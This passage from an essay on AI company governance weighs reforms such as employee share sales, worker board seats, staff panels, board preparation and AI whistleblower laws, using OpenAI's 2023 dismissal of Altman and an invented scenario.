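Regular sales of employee shares shrink the loss without making the job less attractive. They work best if the company fixes the dates in advance and gives independent directors control of the sales, so that no chief executive can offer a sale as a favour or withhold one. The company could also ask buyers to commit to buying whoever runs the company. Buyers would presumably want a discount in return, and a 10 percent discount would cost the engineer $100,000 on a $1 million sale.

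Making staff wait longer for their shares would have the opposite effect, because more of their pay would still be at risk when the directors acted. The longer wait might make staff think further ahead, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers vesting periods much longer than three years unattractive to recruits, and some of the dangers of AI may take decades to appear.

The same chapter discusses tying the number of shares that employees receive to safety goals. Such shares would help only a little in the imagined event, because the company would have to give the engineer twice as many to make up for the halved price. If the directors decided whether the company had met its goals, staff could accuse them of using pay to reward supporters, so the chapter suggests an outside body such as Anthropic's trust instead.

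A company could also raise cash for salaries by selling unusual kinds of debt. One proposal is a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. Another is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. If bringing back the chief executive counted as abandoning it, and the new shares diluted existing ones by 10 percent, the chief executive's return would reduce the engineer's $4.8 million stake by $480,000. That loss is too small to outweigh the $2.4 million the engineer would recover, and few investors want to buy such debt.

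### Giving staff a formal voice

German law gives employees seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses a company's managers. Staff elect a third of its members in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000. In the larger companies, a dismissal first needs two-thirds of the members' votes. If it falls short, a committee has a month to seek a compromise, after which a simple majority is enough. If that vote is tied, the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, has a second vote.

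Suppose the company in the imagined event had a board like this, with six staff directors against the dismissal and six others in favour. The chief executive would still lose the job, by seven votes to six, but only after a month in which everyone could prepare. Directors who feared the chief executive would use that month to stop them would strongly object to the delay. It would also force them to explain themselves before acting, which OpenAI's directors did not do.

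Staff directors could have blocked OpenAI's 2023 board more easily, because executives sat on it. If the board had also included three staff directors who sided with Altman and Brockman, the four directors who wanted to remove Altman would have lost by five votes to four.

Research on worker directors is more encouraging than their opponents expected. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a German reform that stopped requiring certain companies founded after August 1994 to give staff a third of board seats, but kept the rule for slightly older ones. Economists had predicted that owners would invest less if workers had more power. Instead, the companies with worker directors built up more capital, and did not pay noticeably higher wages or make clearly lower profits. In *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004), Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid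 found that companies where staff held half the seats traded at 31 percent less than those where staff held a third. That comparison is less reliable, because the law gives staff half the seats only at larger companies, which differ in other ways.

None of this research covers a mission board. Most German employees also live on their wages, whereas staff at an AI company would be electing directors while holding millions of dollars in shares. If the "superstakeholder" argument is right, they would elect people who protect the share price. Paying the staff directors in cash would not help much, because the voters would still own equity. Staff directors would be most useful on matters that don't affect the share price, or at a company that has already changed how it pays people.

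Share ownership has given OpenAI's staff a small formal role in removing directors. Fried and Reiter report that holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the OpenAI Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. If votes follow the ownership announced in October 2025, staff and investors other than Microsoft hold 64 percent of those votes (47 of 74 percentage points), so they need Microsoft's support to reach two-thirds. Even then, the Foundation can choose the replacements.

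Britain's governance code for listed companies is less demanding. It asks boards to appoint a director from the workforce, set up an advisory panel or make one outside director responsible for listening to staff. Boards that do none of these should explain what they do instead. An advisory panel cannot block the board's decisions. Employees also have little chance of enforcing directors' duties in court, according to *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which studies companies that adopt AI rather than those that build it.

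A staff panel could have told OpenAI's board how much employees trusted Altman. Sutskever had not expected them to mind much if he was fired. The directors could have asked the panel about trust in the chief executive every few months, without revealing their plan, and noticed that the answer differed from what they were hearing in private.

A binding staff vote would give employees more power than they had in November 2023, since they would give up nothing by voting. An advisory secret ballot would be better because it would give directors an honest count of staff opinion without binding them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) describes the OpenAI revolt as "informal unionization without the actual union". The secret ballot is one feature of unions that the November letter lacked.

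### Preparing the board

Directors can reduce what employees stand to lose without changing anyone's pay or votes. As at OpenAI, part of the fall in the company's value would reflect fear that the staff will leave. If that fear accounts for $30 billion of the $50 billion fall and the directors can remove it, the engineer loses $960,000 instead of $2.4 million. On these invented numbers, good preparation by the directors would help more than regular share sales or a guaranteed sale.

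Before removing a chief executive, the directors would need a successor whom the researchers respect and who has agreed to defend the decision. OpenAI's board chose Murati, who had agreed to take the job but not to defend the decision. The directors would also need their own lawyers and press advisers, because the company's lawyers and advisers normally report to the chief executive. Finally, they would need a statement of their reasons ready to send to staff within the hour, supported by evidence they had checked and had their sources' permission to use.

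A board that plans to remove a chief executive may struggle to keep the plan secret. If each person who knows of it has a 5 percent chance of revealing it, four people will keep the secret 81 percent of the time and ten people only 60 percent. Directors can reduce this risk by making most of the preparations routine. If a board already reviews possible successors every year, keeps its own lawyers and regularly meets researchers without the chief executive, doing so again will not reveal the plan.

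Regular meetings would also make the directors better informed. Weiss distinguishes harm that managers cause because their interests conflict with society's from harm they cause by misjudging risks. Directors without a financial stake should cause less harm from conflicting interests, but they may misjudge risks more often because they know less about the technology than the people who build it.

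Filling the board with AI experts may not be the remedy. Tallarita wants directors with "cognitive distance", who see the risks differently from the company's developers. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he thought the board that dismissed Altman may have had too little of this distance because so many members were AI experts, and that its more businesslike successor may have had too little as well. But directors who think differently from the staff will also find it harder to predict how staff will react, so they need people inside the company who will tell them.

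Giving reasons at once is also risky, because a weak explanation may be worse than none. CLS Blue Sky Blog notes that a statement of deep concern about the safety of Altman's strategy would have addressed the core of OpenAI's mission. Such a statement would have helped the directors only if they could support it. If a board cannot privately persuade a few respected researchers, it probably should not expect a public explanation to convince a thousand employees.

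### Protecting people who give warnings

Directors hear about some problems only if employees are willing to report them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish certain staff for doing so. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents may report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

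They can take such a report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone with authority over them at work. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The act also requires the largest developers to have an anonymous channel that keeps any report about an executive or director away from that person.

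In the imagined event, these rules would have most of their effect before the dismissal. An engineer on the safety team who knew that the chief executive had hidden a dangerous test result could tell the directors, giving them evidence from someone other than a frightened deputy. But an engineer outside that team might not qualify for protection. The act also does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper, and it might not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, which is not a public authority.

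A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. Senator Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report dangers to public safety, or security lapses that could let foreigners steal AI technology. Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board was about such lapses. Employees could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and an employment contract could not waive these rights. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

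Neither law would make up for a fall in the share price. If the engineer's report halved the company's value, the engineer would keep the job but lose $2.4 million. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of large penalties, but California's act offers no reward and limits penalties to $1 million per violation. Even if it paid the SEC's highest rate, the engineer would receive at most $300,000 for a single violation. Legal protection therefore works best alongside cash pay for the employees most likely to need that protection.

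*Advanced artificial intelligence at a corporate responsibility crossroads* recommends that employees have a formal role in making a model safe and that an independent federal agency then test it. Tallarita also concludes that governments must take over control of catastrophic risks, partly because a board's power to switch off a system is useless if the system has become uncontrollable. If a regulator could stop a release, a mission board's disputes with its staff would also matter less.

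### Whether a board should be able to ignore its staff

If these reforms went too far, directors who answer to nobody could act against the judgement of everyone who understands the technology. Fried and Reiter warn investors against such directors, and their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the company's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew their Israeli licensee's contract. Their decision led to boycotts and lawsuits that hurt investors. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

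Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and several of the researchers most concerned with safety left. They are right that a board can damage its own mission. But both boards failed partly because someone else could defeat them, so these cases are weaker evidence about what would happen if nobody could. Ben & Jerry's directors would have got their way if Unilever had not kept control of operations.

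A better reason for giving staff some check on the board is that directors make mistakes. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman without hearing his side, and an objection from nearly every employee should make any board reconsider. How much weight the objection deserves depends on why employees object. Suppose half of all such dismissals are mistakes, and that staff who own a lot of equity revolt against 90 percent of the mistaken ones and 80 percent of the sound ones, because both reduce the share price. A revolt then raises the chance that the directors are wrong from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If staff on cash pay revolted against 90 percent of the mistaken dismissals but only 30 percent of the sound ones, a revolt would raise it to 75 percent.

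The numbers are invented, but they suggest that changing how staff are paid could both protect the board and give directors a much better reason to listen when staff tell them they are wrong.
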